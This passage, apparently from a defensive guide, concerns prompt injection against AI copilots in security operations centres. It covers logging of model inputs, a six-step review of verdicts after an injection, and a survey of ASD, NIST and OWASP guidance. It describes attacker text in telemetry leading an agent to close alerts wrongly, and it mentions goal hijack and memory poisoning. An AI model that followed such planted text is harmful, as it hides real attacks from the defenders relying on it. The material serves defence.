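For each run, the SOC should save the exact text the model received, the source of each part, the model version, the instructions, the tool calls and the final answer. Saving links to the original records takes less space, but the links stop working when the SIEM deletes old logs. A reasonable compromise is to keep full copies for alerts the copilot closed and for any run in which it took an action.

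These records contain the attacker's text, so a copilot shouldn't later retrieve them as trusted history. It also shouldn't be able to alter them. The joint guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using model inputs, decision traces and policy checks to detect misuse of AI. The SOC can search incoming telemetry for text that looks like an instruction to an AI, or for full sentences in fields that normally contain only a name or a number. A match should raise an alert that the copilot can't close. Like guardrail classifiers, these searches will probably miss many false explanations.

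### Checking past verdicts after a successful injection

One confirmed injection means that earlier verdicts may also be wrong. The SOC could work through them in this order:

1. Stop the copilot from closing alerts or taking action, and save its logs and memory.
2. Search all telemetry for the same text, similar wording and other activity from the same source.
3. Find every run in which the model received any of that text. Include runs that received it through a summary, a ticket or the agent's memory.
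4. Repeat those runs without the text and have analysts review every verdict that changes. Analysts should also review the most serious alerts whose verdicts stay the same, because the copilot may have been wrong for another reason.
5. Reopen the affected alerts and reverse any harmful actions.
6. Add the text to the test set, correct the weakness and test again before restoring the copilot's authority.

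Good records make it much faster to find alerts that an injection caused the agent to close wrongly. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day, 100 of them because of text an outsider could have written, and the SOC discovers the injection after three weeks. If the SOC has a record of what the model read, analysts could start with those 2,100 closures, or fewer if the search narrows them down. Otherwise, they might have to check all 21,000. At two minutes per closure, the record could cut the review from 700 hours to 70.

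### What official and community guidance covers

The Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, from May 2026, is the most specific to security operations. It advises organisations that feed logs into AI systems to use safeguards against prompt injection, and it lists questions for vendors about manipulation, uncertainty and audit records. It doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or a number of trials, so each SOC has to choose its own.

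The joint guidance on agents, also from May 2026, applies to any organisation and recommends using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with most SOC work. The Directorate's own advice on cyber defence goes further, describing AI that runs several response playbooks at once while people oversee high-impact decisions. A SOC could follow much of both by letting an agent investigate widely but take only small, reversible actions.

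Several documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cover parts of this subject. On 16 December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), with comments open until 30 January 2026. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reports that the draft gives agents triaging SOC alerts as an example. NIST has since renamed the project, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

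On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents involving highly capable agents. It mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate such agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It recommends collecting evidence and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work, and both steps would help a SOC.

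However, its main definition of an incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this treats an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. The definition would therefore exclude a SOC agent following planted text, although the practical advice would still be useful.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its incident-response guide for AI and may revise its log-management guide to cover telemetry, provenance and forensic evidence. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and their mitigations, with comments due by 18 December. The draft is general, but it could give SOCs and vendors shared terms for their tests.

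OWASP, a community organisation for software security, published its top ten risks for agentic applications on 9 December 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list covers agents of every kind and includes agent goal hijack, which LatticeFlow AI says can happen through deceptive tool outputs or poisoned external data. That description would include telemetry injection. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also names memory and context poisoning and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. Aikido reports that the list introduces the principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks.
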